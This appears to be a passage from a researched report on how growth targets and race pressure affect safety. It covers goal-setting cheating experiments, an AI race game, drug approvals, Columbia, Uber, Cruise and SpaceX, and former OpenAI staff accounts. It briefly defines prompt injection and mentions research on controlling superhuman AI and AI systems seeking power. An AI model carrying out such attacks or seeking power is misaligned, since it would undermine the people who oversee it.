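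But the students with stretch goals also became less committed to them. The two groups began about equally committed, but by the third round average commitment was 4.0 for stretch goals and 6.1 for moderate ones, on a scale from 0 to 10. Gary and colleagues estimated from these answers and from past profits that students with the $820 million goal were really aiming for about $438 million. If staff at an AI lab react the same way, a target that the lab keeps missing will gradually have less effect on their decisions, unless investors or contracts hold the company to the original number.

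Some airlines went bankrupt, and others took less risk and stayed just above bankruptcy. The paper does not report how many airlines in each group went bankrupt, so it gives no direct evidence that stretch goals made bankruptcy more likely. It also records a bankrupt airline's profit as of when it failed, which limits how bad the worst results can look. The players had no safety decisions to make, so "risk" here means business risk, as it did in the studies of Japanese shipbuilders.

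### Overstating results after a near miss

A person who falls short of a goal can also lie about it. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, gave 154 undergraduates one minute to make as many words as they could from seven letters, and repeated this for seven rounds. They told some students to do their best and gave others a goal of nine words, which matched the 90th percentile in a pilot test. Some of the students with a goal could also keep $2 for each round in which they reached it.

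The students then checked their own work with a Scrabble dictionary and reported whether they had made nine valid words in each round. They put their anonymous worksheets and reports in separate sealed boxes. The researchers could match each worksheet to its report because an extra round gave every student a different set of letters.

| | Do your best | Goal without pay | Goal with pay |
|---|---|---|---|
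| Students | 57 | 44 | 53 |
| Overstated at least once | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| Overstated in rounds with exactly eight valid words | 4 of 27 | 10 of 29 | 16 of 33 |

With the paid goal, the share of students who overstated rose by about 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 34). The evidence that the unpaid goal increased lying is weaker. Schweitzer and colleagues used one-sided tests, which assume in advance that a goal can only increase lying. A two-sided test of the unpaid goal's 12-point increase gives a p-value of about 0.10, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The difference between the paid and unpaid goals could also be due to chance. The goals did not reliably lead students to produce more words, perhaps because one minute leaves little room for extra effort.

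Students with a goal were most likely to overstate when they had made eight words. Some of this could be honest error, since a student with eight valid words and one invalid one can easily count nine. But students without a goal could make the same mistake, and they overstated in only 15% of such rounds, compared with 48% for those with a paid goal. Even so, about 70% of the students with a paid goal never overstated. Most students who took unearned money seem to have wanted an excuse for it, since only one took money, a single dollar, without claiming a result to justify it.

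A test result at an AI lab can fall just short of a threshold, much as eight words fell just short of the goal in the experiment. Suppose a safeguard has to block 99% of attacks and blocks 98.6%. An engineer could exclude a few disputed cases or run the test again, and either might be defensible. If growth targets distort such decisions, reported results should cluster just on the passing side of the threshold. An outside evaluator could check for this by rerunning the tests. Schweitzer and colleagues expected goals to have less effect where other people can see the results.

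### Repeated goals and later studies

Most companies set a new target as soon as the old one expires. Welsh and Ordóñez (2014), in *The dark side of consecutive high performance goals*, studied the effect of successive goals by giving people high, low, rising or falling goals over several rounds, or telling them to do their best. According to Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers*, the participants were 159 undergraduates doing paid tasks. More people cheated when they had high goals, and the effect grew with each further high goal. Starting with a high goal also increased cheating when the later goals were lower. If the same is true of companies, lowering a target after a hard quarter will not immediately undo its effect.

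Welsh and Ordóñez explained this by depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use. *Do aggressive goals drive unethical behavior?* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2016) describes how the goals raised motivation and effort at first, before the continued pressure wore people down. This explanation is less well supported than the result itself. In 2016 Martin Hagger and colleagues reported that 23 laboratories had tried to reproduce a standard depletion effect and found an effect close to zero. Months of late nights before a launch may still impair people's judgment, but a short laboratory session is poor evidence of that.

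The kind of goal may matter as well as its difficulty. *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side* (Welsh, Bush and colleagues, 2019) compared outcome goals, where people aim for a set result, with learning goals, where they aim to find out how to do something. Learning goals reduced unethical behavior without reducing performance, while outcome goals had a worse effect when they were difficult. For a safety team, an outcome goal might be to finish testing by March, and a learning goal might be to discover how attackers get past a safeguard.

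People under pressure may not think of what they are doing as cheating. Welsh, Baer and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Motivated to disengage* that high goals change how people reason about right and wrong, as well as what they want. Ordóñez and Welsh (2015) argued in the review *Immoral goals* that a goal can also make people less likely to notice an ethical question. If so, asking staff whether anyone has broken a rule would miss much of the problem.

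These studies extend the 2004 experiment without repeating it exactly, and many share authors. There seems to be no meta-analysis of the results on cheating, so the best estimate of the effect still comes from single experiments with wide margins of error. Researchers have measured the benefits of goals far better. In 2002 Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, the leading researchers on goal setting, reported that specific, hard goals improved performance by 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations compared with telling people to do their best.

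Surveys can cover real jobs, which these experiments mostly do not. In *Stretch goals and unethical behavior*, Chen, Zhang and Jia (2021) surveyed 350 MBA students in northwestern China in two phases. They found that stretch goals were linked to unethical behavior through "ambivalent identification", the feeling of being both attached to an employer and at odds with it. The link was stronger in workplaces that people saw as competitive.

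However, nobody assigned these goals at random. A company that sets extreme goals may also have weak oversight or hire people who care less about rules. Employees who already resent their employer may both describe its goals as impossible and feel freer to cheat. Asking questions in two phases helps to establish whether the goals or the cheating came first, but it doesn't rule out these explanations. The survey adds little to the evidence that goals cause cheating, though it suggests that the laboratory results are not confined to word games.

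### The dispute over goal setting

In *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues argued that managers treat goals like an over-the-counter remedy when they should treat them like prescription medicine. They warned that goals lead people to neglect anything the goals don't cover, take too many risks and cheat.

In a 1990 study, Barry Staw and Richard Boettger asked students to proofread a paragraph for a college brochure that contained errors of both grammar and content. Students told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than students told specifically to correct one. In a 1992 study of choosing stocks, Stephen Gilliland and Ronald Landis gave people goals for both quantity and quality. When both goals were hard, people sacrificed quality. A lab with hard targets for both growth and safety could sacrifice safety in the same way.

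The rest of their evidence came from companies. Sears gave its car repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour, and the staff sold customers unnecessary repairs. Lee Iacocca, then a senior executive at Ford, demanded a car that would weigh under 2,000 pounds, cost under $2,000 and be on sale in 1970. According to Ordóñez and colleagues, managers signed off on safety checks that nobody had done, and the resulting car, the Pinto, had a fuel tank that could catch fire in a collision.

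Locke and Latham replied with "Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?" According to CBS News, they mainly accused their critics of relying too much on anecdotes and of generally poor scholarship. They treated controlled studies as the standard of evidence, and hundreds of these showed that goals improve performance. They wrote of the 2004 cheating experiment, "fair enough, but is this a typical finding?"

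The critics quoted this line in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009) and agreed that the finding was not typical. They said this was their point, because most experiments on goals give people no opportunity to cheat. They compared the company stories to early reports of heart attacks among people taking the painkiller Vioxx, which were a reason to investigate the drug but not proof that it was dangerous. They also cited General Motors, whose executives wore pins with the number 29 in 2002 to promote a goal of 29% of the American market. The company had 28.2% and offered interest-free loans to win buyers while losing money on its cars. In *Science and Ethics*, Latham and Locke (2009) again discussed what should count as evidence against goal setting.

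Locke and Latham were right about the company stories. The critics chose companies where something had gone wrong, and we can't know how those companies would have behaved without the goal. The stories can also be inaccurate. *Goals Gone Wild* repeats the claim that Ford calculated it would be cheaper to pay for lawsuits than to repair the Pinto. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz had argued in 1991 that the calculation was written for regulators and covered American cars in general.

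The critics were right that studies with no opportunity to cheat are no evidence that goals don't cause cheating, however many such studies there are. Locke and Latham themselves wrote in 2006 that harder goals improve performance so long as people are committed to the goal, able to reach it, and free of conflicting goals. A stretch goal makes the first two conditions harder to meet, as the airline experiment showed. A lab that wants both a fast launch and thorough testing does not meet the third. Neither side compared the benefits and harms of goals on a common scale, so the critics' claim that the harms outweigh the benefits in many situations remains a judgment.

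### A race between safe and unsafe development

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, directly tested how people behave in a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each played one of two companies racing to develop a technology. In every round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

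The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30% chance of losing everything.

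Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The data did not support two predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had made before collecting it: that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's taste for gambling would help predict their choices.

The difference between the 10% group and the others is hard to interpret. The researchers added this group after seeing how people behaved in the first two, so its members were not a random part of the same sample. In the 10% group, 69% were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The groups no longer differed significantly once the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

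The game's scoring makes the frequent Unsafe choices less surprising. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90%. If both players always choose Safe, they tie and each gets 59 points, 9 from the rounds and 50 from the prize. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins outright with 110.4 points and a 10% chance of losing them all, for an average of about 99. But if both always choose Unsafe, each has 68 points and a 90% chance of losing them all, for an average of only 6.8. Each player therefore has a strong reason to be slightly less safe than the other, but both do badly if they keep acting on it.

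The experiment only weakly supports the title's claim about falling behind, which comes from an exploratory analysis, meaning one that the researchers chose after seeing the data. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further ahead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices (p = 0.11). But after a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that leaders were more likely to choose it again. A simpler analysis that averages over these situations shows no sign that falling behind made people less safe.

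The evidence that players followed their opponents is stronger. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that this is only an association, because each choice depends on the whole history of the game. It still fits a common worry that when one AI lab shortens its tests, the next lab has a reason to do the same.

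Fernández Domingos and Han recommend reducing competitive pressure, but every player in their experiment had a rival, so the results don't show how people would choose without one. No player had a growth target either, so the experiment can't show whether a lab that cuts its tests is reacting to its own target or to a competitor.

### What carries over to an AI lab

The cheating experiments are more relevant to how staff report test results than to how much testing a lab does, because an executive can cut three weeks of tests to five days without lying to anyone. The airline experiment is closer to that decision because the players took risks openly, but it measured only profit.

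The small stakes in these experiments are an obvious weakness. Participants could win or lose at most a few dozen dollars, while an engineer at a lab may own shares worth millions. Larger rewards make cheating more tempting, but the engineer could also lose a career or face a lawsuit, so it isn't clear whether higher stakes would increase or reduce cheating. The 2004 experiment also gave its students strong anonymity, which is rare in an office.

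Experience may not protect against the effects of a stretch goal. The managers in the airline study averaged more than ten years of work experience, and stretch goals still made their results more variable, although they were new to running that airline. Engineers at an AI lab know their own systems much better, but each new model can do things nobody has dealt with before, so their experience only partly helps them judge the risks.

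Working in teams could limit the effects of stretch goals. In the airline studies, a stretch goal roughly doubled the standard deviation of profit for teams and more than quadrupled it for students playing alone. Gary and colleagues suggest that groups are usually more cautious than individuals, but their two studies also differed in the players' ages and pay. The cheating studies provide no comparable evidence on teams. At a lab, several people normally see an important test result, so a false report would require many people to be mistaken or stay silent. That makes simple lying harder, but a group can also persuade itself that a doubtful result is good enough.

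The researchers also set all the goals in these experiments. Most lab employees likewise work toward targets chosen by someone above them. A founder who picks the target may react differently to missing it, perhaps defending it longer because it was their idea, or dropping it sooner because nobody can stop them. Schweitzer and colleagues noted that people may behave differently under goals they set themselves, but did not test this.

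The largest gap in these experiments is harm to outsiders. A bankrupt airline hurt only its player's results, an invented word cost the researchers at most $2, and a setback in the race wiped out the winner's own earnings. People might take more care when a stranger would suffer, or less because they would not suffer themselves. A better experiment could test this by deducting the cost of an accident from a bystander's pay. It could also independently vary whether players had a growth target and whether they had a rival, to separate the effect of a target from that of competition, which none of the existing experiments can do.

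## Growth pressure and accidents in other industries

People at real companies bear risks that someone else chose, unlike the people in the experiments. Researchers have used injury records and drug safety reports to compare thousands of workplaces and approvals, most of which never came near a disaster. Accident investigations give far more detail about individual decisions, but they begin only after something has gone wrong.

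### Injuries at firms that just meet forecasts

Stock analysts publish forecasts of a listed company's earnings, and investors can react badly to even a small shortfall. eBay's shares fell 22% when it missed a forecast by one cent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) examines whether more workers get hurt at companies that only just reach the forecast. These companies are more likely than others to have strained to reach it.

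Researchers matched company accounts with injury records from the US workplace safety regulator. The sample covered 868 firms and 35,350 establishment-years (an establishment-year is one factory, shop or other site in one year), according to *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), MEC&F Expert Engineers' repost of the researchers' own article. Injury and illness rates were 5% to 15% higher at firms that met or just beat their earnings forecast than at firms that missed it or beat it comfortably. About one worker in 24 was injured in the first group and one in 27 in the second, according to the trade publication OHS Insider. At a company with 10,000 workers, that is about 46 more injuries a year.

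Among firms that narrowly met their forecasts, injuries were more common where managers had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight, and where each worker produced more. The link between forecasts and injuries was weaker in highly unionized industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at firms with many government contracts, all settings where managers have more reason to notice injuries. If the same is true of AI labs, growth targets should do less damage where the lab pays for the harm.

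The main weakness of this interpretation is that firms were not randomly assigned to the group that just met its forecasts. A late rush of orders could lift a company to its forecast and also exhaust its workers, even if no manager cared about the forecast. Comparing these firms with ones that beat their forecasts comfortably helps address this problem, since many of those firms were presumably busy too. But badly run firms may be more likely both to narrowly meet their forecasts and to have accidents.

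Analysts may also make workplaces safer. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that firms followed by more analysts had lower injury rates, especially where internal governance was weak. An AI lab that goes public would face both analysts' forecasts and their scrutiny.

### Drugs approved before a deadline

A drug approval resembles a lab's release review more than a factory injury does. In both, reviewers have limited time to weigh evidence of harm, and any harm appears later, among users. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers 3,312 US approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea up to 2014. Almost 19% of the approvals came in December, more than twice the average for other months.

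The researchers knew of no agency with a formal year-end quota, and the budget year of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ends in September. They concluded that reviewers were finishing pending work before the holidays.

Drugs approved in December later drew about 20% more reports of adverse effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. The published standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 6% to 32% for Europe and about zero to 50% for the US.

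Companies might have timed their weakest applications for a busy month. To test this, Cohen and colleagues looked at US drugs whose applications were due for a decision in December, regardless of when the decision came. These drugs had no more adverse reports than others. Drugs approved in December were also no more novel than others, and the US result held after the researchers controlled for the size of each drug's market. An unmeasured difference between the drugs could still explain the result. However, December approvals averaged more reports per drug in years when December had a larger share of the approvals, as one would expect if hurry were the cause.

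The evidence on formal deadlines is more disputed. The trade magazine MM+M reported on a 2008 study in which 14% of the 97 drugs approved in the two months before an FDA deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 others. Cohen and colleagues cite two later analyses that challenged how robust this finding was. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

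A hurried approval can still do more good than harm. If regulators are usually too cautious, a faster review gets useful drugs to patients sooner. AI labs make a similar argument for iterative deployment. Cohen and colleagues estimated that rushed reviews caused 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year, but they could not count the lives that the drugs saved. The estimate is also rough because they attributed the extra reported deaths to hurry. However, even someone who thinks reviews take too long has no reason to want a less careful one in December than in October. Likewise, someone who thinks AI labs test for too long has no reason to want shorter test periods at the end of a quarter.

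Cohen and colleagues think hurried reviewers lean toward approving drugs, rather than rejecting more of them, because outsiders can count approvals at once, while harm from a drug may take years to appear. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also predicts a bias toward results that are easy to measure over those that are not.

### *Columbia* and the February 2004 date

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven people aboard. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing.

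NASA planned to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on February 19, 2004. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the date was realistic when managers adopted it in 2001. Delays then used up the spare time and made the same target much more extreme, but NASA kept the date because it feared losing political support for the station. By late 2002, it had to prepare and launch 10 flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the launch date. Managers skipped or deferred some required tests and planned work through the holidays, but still expected to be a month or two late.

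The clearest warning came in October 2002, when foam from the same part of the tank struck a booster during the launch of another shuttle, *Atlantis*. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying this as an anomaly, which would have required engineers to fix the problem or show that it was harmless before the next flight. Managers had classified every earlier foam loss of this kind that they knew about as an anomaly. This time they asked instead for a study, due after the next launch, and later postponed the due date until after *Columbia*'s flight as well.

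Part of the justification for flying was that three known foam losses from this area had not endangered a shuttle. That was very weak evidence, because even if one such loss in four destroyed the shuttle, three in a row would be harmless 42% of the time. The briefing slides also wrongly stated that the design of this part of the tank had not changed.

After *Columbia* launched, engineers saw the foam strike on film and asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers declined to get them. The accident investigation board concluded that the managers were mostly concerned about how the strike might affect the schedule. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, wrote during the flight that the earlier rationale for continuing to fly had been "lousy".

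The Columbia Accident Investigation Board formally found only that the schedule for meeting the 2004 date "may have begun to influence" decisions, including the one about the *Atlantis* foam. Its *Executive Summary* lists schedule pressure alongside tight budgets, poor communication and reliance on past success. NASA had also tolerated foam damage for years, which the board called normalization of deviance. In 1992, one office called such damage an accepted risk. The 2004 date cannot explain that tolerance, but it may explain why managers abandoned one of the last formal checks a decade later.

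Harold Gehman, chairman of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, said that every manager denied there was schedule pressure and every ordinary worker reported a lot of it (Cowing, 2003, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*). The board agreed with the workers. Even a sincere denial from an AI lab's executive is therefore weak evidence that the lab's growth targets don't affect its staff.

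The board wrote that aggressive schedules are often a sign of a healthy institution, but it recommended that NASA keep checking whether its deadlines matched its resources and whether any added risk was acceptable.

### Uber's fatal crash

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. The New York Times reported days later that Uber hoped to open a driverless taxi service in Arizona by the end of that year, and that staff were preparing a demonstration for the new chief executive. Uber had also recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

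Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing group, warned executives by email that the cars were having too many accidents and that their operators lacked proper training. The Information published the email that December.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, or about 370 feet away at 45 miles an hour. The software never recognized her as a pedestrian. The NTSB also found that Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking, and that Uber's own software would not brake hard to soften an unavoidable crash. Uber said it had restricted emergency braking to prevent erratic driving. It relied on the operator to intervene, but she was looking down toward her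 phone.

The NTSB found that the Uber operator's distraction was the probable cause of the 2018 crash. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to guard against their inattention as contributing factors, and attributed all of these to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and the fact that Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said Uber "did not make safety the top priority", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

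The NTSB did not list a growth target among the causes of the crash. Uber's planned taxi service makes time pressure plausible, but an engineer might disable emergency braking for a smoother ride even without a deadline. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's safety systems available again. Laing (2020) reported in *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* that the company also promised in 2020 to publish more safety information.

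### Cruise and Waymo

Cruise, the driverless-taxi company owned mainly by General Motors, had a clearer growth target. In 2023 GM still expected it to make $1 billion in revenue in 2025, and Cruise was expanding quickly into new cities. That August, California's Department of Motor Vehicles told Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire truck.

On October 2, another driver's car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to the outside review that Cruise (2024) filed with California regulators. Staff who met officials that day decided to play the full video without explaining it. Connection problems probably kept officials in three meetings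 from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel carried out the review for Cruise and GM, reading more than 205,000 documents and interviewing 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Its lawyers found that Cruise's leaders had become fixated on correcting news reports that wrongly blamed its car for the first impact. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to officials, but found no intent to deceive. Cruise accepted the conclusions, Fortune (2024) reported. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted in a deal with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

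The review cannot show whether Cruise expanded too fast to be safe, because the lawyers were not asked to assess the safety of its cars. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that company insiders blamed a culture that put speed ahead of safety. The review is better evidence of how Cruise handled bad news, though a company with no growth target would also want to protect its reputation.

Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, moved more slowly than Cruise in San Francisco. Cruise began charging the public for driverless rides there in June 2022, and Waymo in August 2023. Waymo kept expanding afterward, while GM stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024.

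Waymo and Cruise differed in more than patience, so patience may not explain why Waymo was safer. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, four years before Cruise existed. Waymo also had extreme targets. In 2018 it announced plans for up to 20,000 Jaguar cars within about two years, enough for a million trips a day, and it fell far short. The important difference may be how each company reacted when its cars weren't ready.

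Chance could also produce this contrast. Suppose two equally safe companies each have one severe accident per 10 million miles on average, and each drives 5 million miles. The chance that one has at least one accident and the other has none is about 48%. Researchers would need many companies, or far more miles, to learn much from such a comparison.

### Injuries at SpaceX

SpaceX is a closer comparison for a company whose founder sets extreme deadlines. In November 2023 Marisa Taylor reported for Reuters that workers at Elon Musk's rocket company had suffered at least 600 previously unreported injuries since 2014, including amputations and serious head injuries. Current and former employees blamed the injuries on the rush to meet Musk's goals for reaching Mars. In 2022 the launch and manufacturing site near Brownsville, Texas, had 4.8 injuries per 100 workers, against an industry average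 of 0.8. SpaceX did not respond to Reuters' questions.

The injury rate at Brownsville was twice the average for American construction that year, which was about 2.4. SpaceX was building a launch site there as well as making rockets, so the industry average alone may be an unfair comparison. Employees' accounts connect the injuries to deadlines more directly than the figures do, though people with complaints may have been more willing to talk.

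SpaceX's Falcon rockets were very reliable over the same period, launching 96 times in 2023 without a failure. The company moved fast and still got excellent results where a failure would be public and expensive, even as many workers got hurt. An AI lab could similarly keep its service running almost without interruption while neglecting harms that are harder to see.

### Hindsight and missing successes

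Accident reports, like the three disasters that Barkett and colleagues chose, can make growth pressure look more dangerous than it is, because investigators don't write long reports on rushed launches that went well. Suppose 80 of the 100 organizations in an industry work under heavy schedule pressure, and that the pressure has no effect on safety. If ten organizations have accidents, investigators will find schedule pressure at about eight of them. Someone who read only those ten reports could easily think that pressure caused the accidents.

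Knowing the outcome of a decision also changes how people judge it. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, some participants decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and about a quarter said it should. Others learned that the city had skipped the precaution and a flood had followed. More than half of this second group judged the city negligent, though both groups had the same evidence about the risk. Like the second group, an investigator reading Miller's email to Uber's executives knows what happened next. Most companies receive many emails raising concerns, and only a few come just before a death.

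This objection doesn't apply to some of the evidence on *Columbia*. Ham called the flight rationale "lousy" before anyone knew the shuttle was doomed, and the error about the tank's design would have been an error even if the crew had landed safely. The board also compared *Columbia* with a 1988 flight of *Atlantis*, which survived despite being badly damaged by debris during launch. Mission control told the *Atlantis* crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. *Columbia* had no arm on its last flight, but managers could have asked for pictures from elsewhere. The comparison shows that NASA had once handled a similar warning more carefully, though much else had changed in 14 years.

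The injury and drug studies largely avoid both problems. They include the firms and reviews that turned out well, and the researchers applied the same measure to all of them. But they mostly concern frequent, limited harms. When workplace injuries rise by 12%, the chance of a catastrophe could rise by much more or much less.

### What carries over to AI

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that AI developers are ignoring lessons from earlier disasters because they treat AI as a completely new kind of technology. One lesson concerns what the paper calls permanent rush cultures, in which organizations make up for delays by cutting into safety margins. At Chernobyl, operators postponed a safety test until late at night so that the plant could keep supplying factories that had end-of-quarter production quotas to meet. The late shift did not recognize the danger the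 delay had created. The deadline came from the plant's customers, and a large client's launch date could create a similar risk at an AI lab.

Kroll and colleagues warn that components that each work as intended can still cause an accident together. A lab that tests a model and its filters separately may miss what happens when a user combines the model with other software.

They list the AI industry's equivalents of each lesson, including safety reviews that cannot stop a launch and goals that reward releases, but don't measure how common these are or compare one lab with another. Their cases are also nearly all disasters, so they share the weakness of accident reports. They acknowledge part of this problem, noting that an absence of visible trouble does not show that a precaution worked.

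Kroll and colleagues take their most practical example from the technology industry's success at keeping websites running. Engineers and managers agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate. A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up those minutes, the team delays new features until it is reliable again. Managers can usually overrule the delay, but they have to justify their decision afterward. Kroll and colleagues think the method works because leaders commit to it before they are under pressure to approve a particular launch.

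A lab could set a similar budget for safeguard failures and delay its next release when testers find too many. But engineers notice an outage within minutes, while a safeguard can fail for months before anyone finds out. Testers with less time will also find fewer failures, so a rushed lab could appear well within its budget. The lab would have to set the amount of testing in advance, as well as the number of failures it will accept.

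## What current and former employees report

Employees at AI labs can see things that an outside investigator would have to reconstruct later, such as how long testers had before a launch or what happened to a warning. Their accounts are most useful on matters they handled directly, because each person sees only part of what happens. The head of a research team knows how much computing power the team received but may never learn who got the rest. Someone who writes safety reports sees many launches, though not always the sales forecasts that influenced the launch dates.

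### The pace of launches

David Robinson made the fullest complaint about time pressure in an October 2026 essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and takes less care than it should. Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). In three and a half years at the company, he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). That is about one launch every three and a half months if they were evenly spaced.

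Robinson also explained why he had not stayed to push for changes. He wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time even to consider big ones. TechCrunch published the passage, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relayed it. In Sitkin's terms, the safety staff had no slack. A team that finishes the report on one model just as work on the next begins can't easily ask whether its reports are good enough.

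This is evidence of a fast pace, but it doesn't show that testers ran out of time before any particular launch. A safety team can also be busy because its company keeps adding new checks.

Calvin French-Owen worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025 and helped build Codex, an AI agent that writes software. In his July 2025 essay "Reflections on OpenAI", he wrote that a small team built and launched Codex in seven weeks, working most nights until 11 or midnight. The company grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 during his year there. He mostly admired its speed and thought safety was "more of a thing than you might guess". Many of his colleagues worked on hate speech, bioweapons, self-harm and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. He saw less work on long-term dangers, such as AI systems seeking power.

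Altman has said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Robinson and French-Owen both describe a company where the pace of work depended on launches, though only Robinson thought this made the company careless.

### Computing power and staff

Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling to get enough computing power (quoted in Lawfare). He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’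 over AI safety*).

Leike is a more reliable source on how much computing power his team received than on why it didn't get more. The missing computing power could have gone to ChatGPT, to training the next model or to other research, and a general shortage might have hurt every team. Leike thought the cause was a difference in priorities, which he said he had been disagreeing about with the company's leaders for some time. Altman replied that Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The next day, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that it would be fine if meeting their safety standards delayed releases.

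French-Owen's more favorable account is compatible with Leike's. A filter that stops a chatbot from producing hate speech also makes the chatbot easier to sell, so in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, work on one task supports the other. Research on controlling future systems does little to attract users this quarter. A growing lab could therefore hire hundreds of people for practical safety work while its researchers on long-term safety struggled to get computing power.

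Brockman said in September 2026 that a great deal of computing power had gone into safety and alignment work (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) for the model Astra, according to 卜 in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*. He added that safety, alignment and capability were equal requirements and had to advance together. He gave no figure, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the share of computing power for long-term research has risen since Leike left.

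Staff numbers are another measure of resources. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). That August he told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the researchers working on the safety of AGI had left. He suspected that most of them shared his worries, but he could not speak for all. Some may have had better offers, and a team that replaces the people who leave loses experience but does not shrink.

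### Advertising and daily users

Zoë Hitzig, an economist, spent two years at OpenAI working on how it built and priced its models. She resigned in February 2026, on the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in an essay for the New York Times. People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no hidden agenda, and she worried that advertising would give the company a reason to exploit what they had said. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself, since AI is expensive to run.

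OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and to keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow these rules but thought later ones might not, because by then the company would depend on a business that rewarded breaking the rules. She pointed to Facebook, which made early promises about privacy and later weakened them.

Advertising changes how much OpenAI earns from an extra hour of chatting. A subscriber pays $20 a month however much she uses the product, so each additional conversation costs OpenAI a little money. With ads, the same conversation can bring money in, and using A/B tests to choose whichever version keeps people talking would raise revenue directly. The difference is limited, since a subscription business also needs people to come back and renew. OpenAI says that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and that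 it puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

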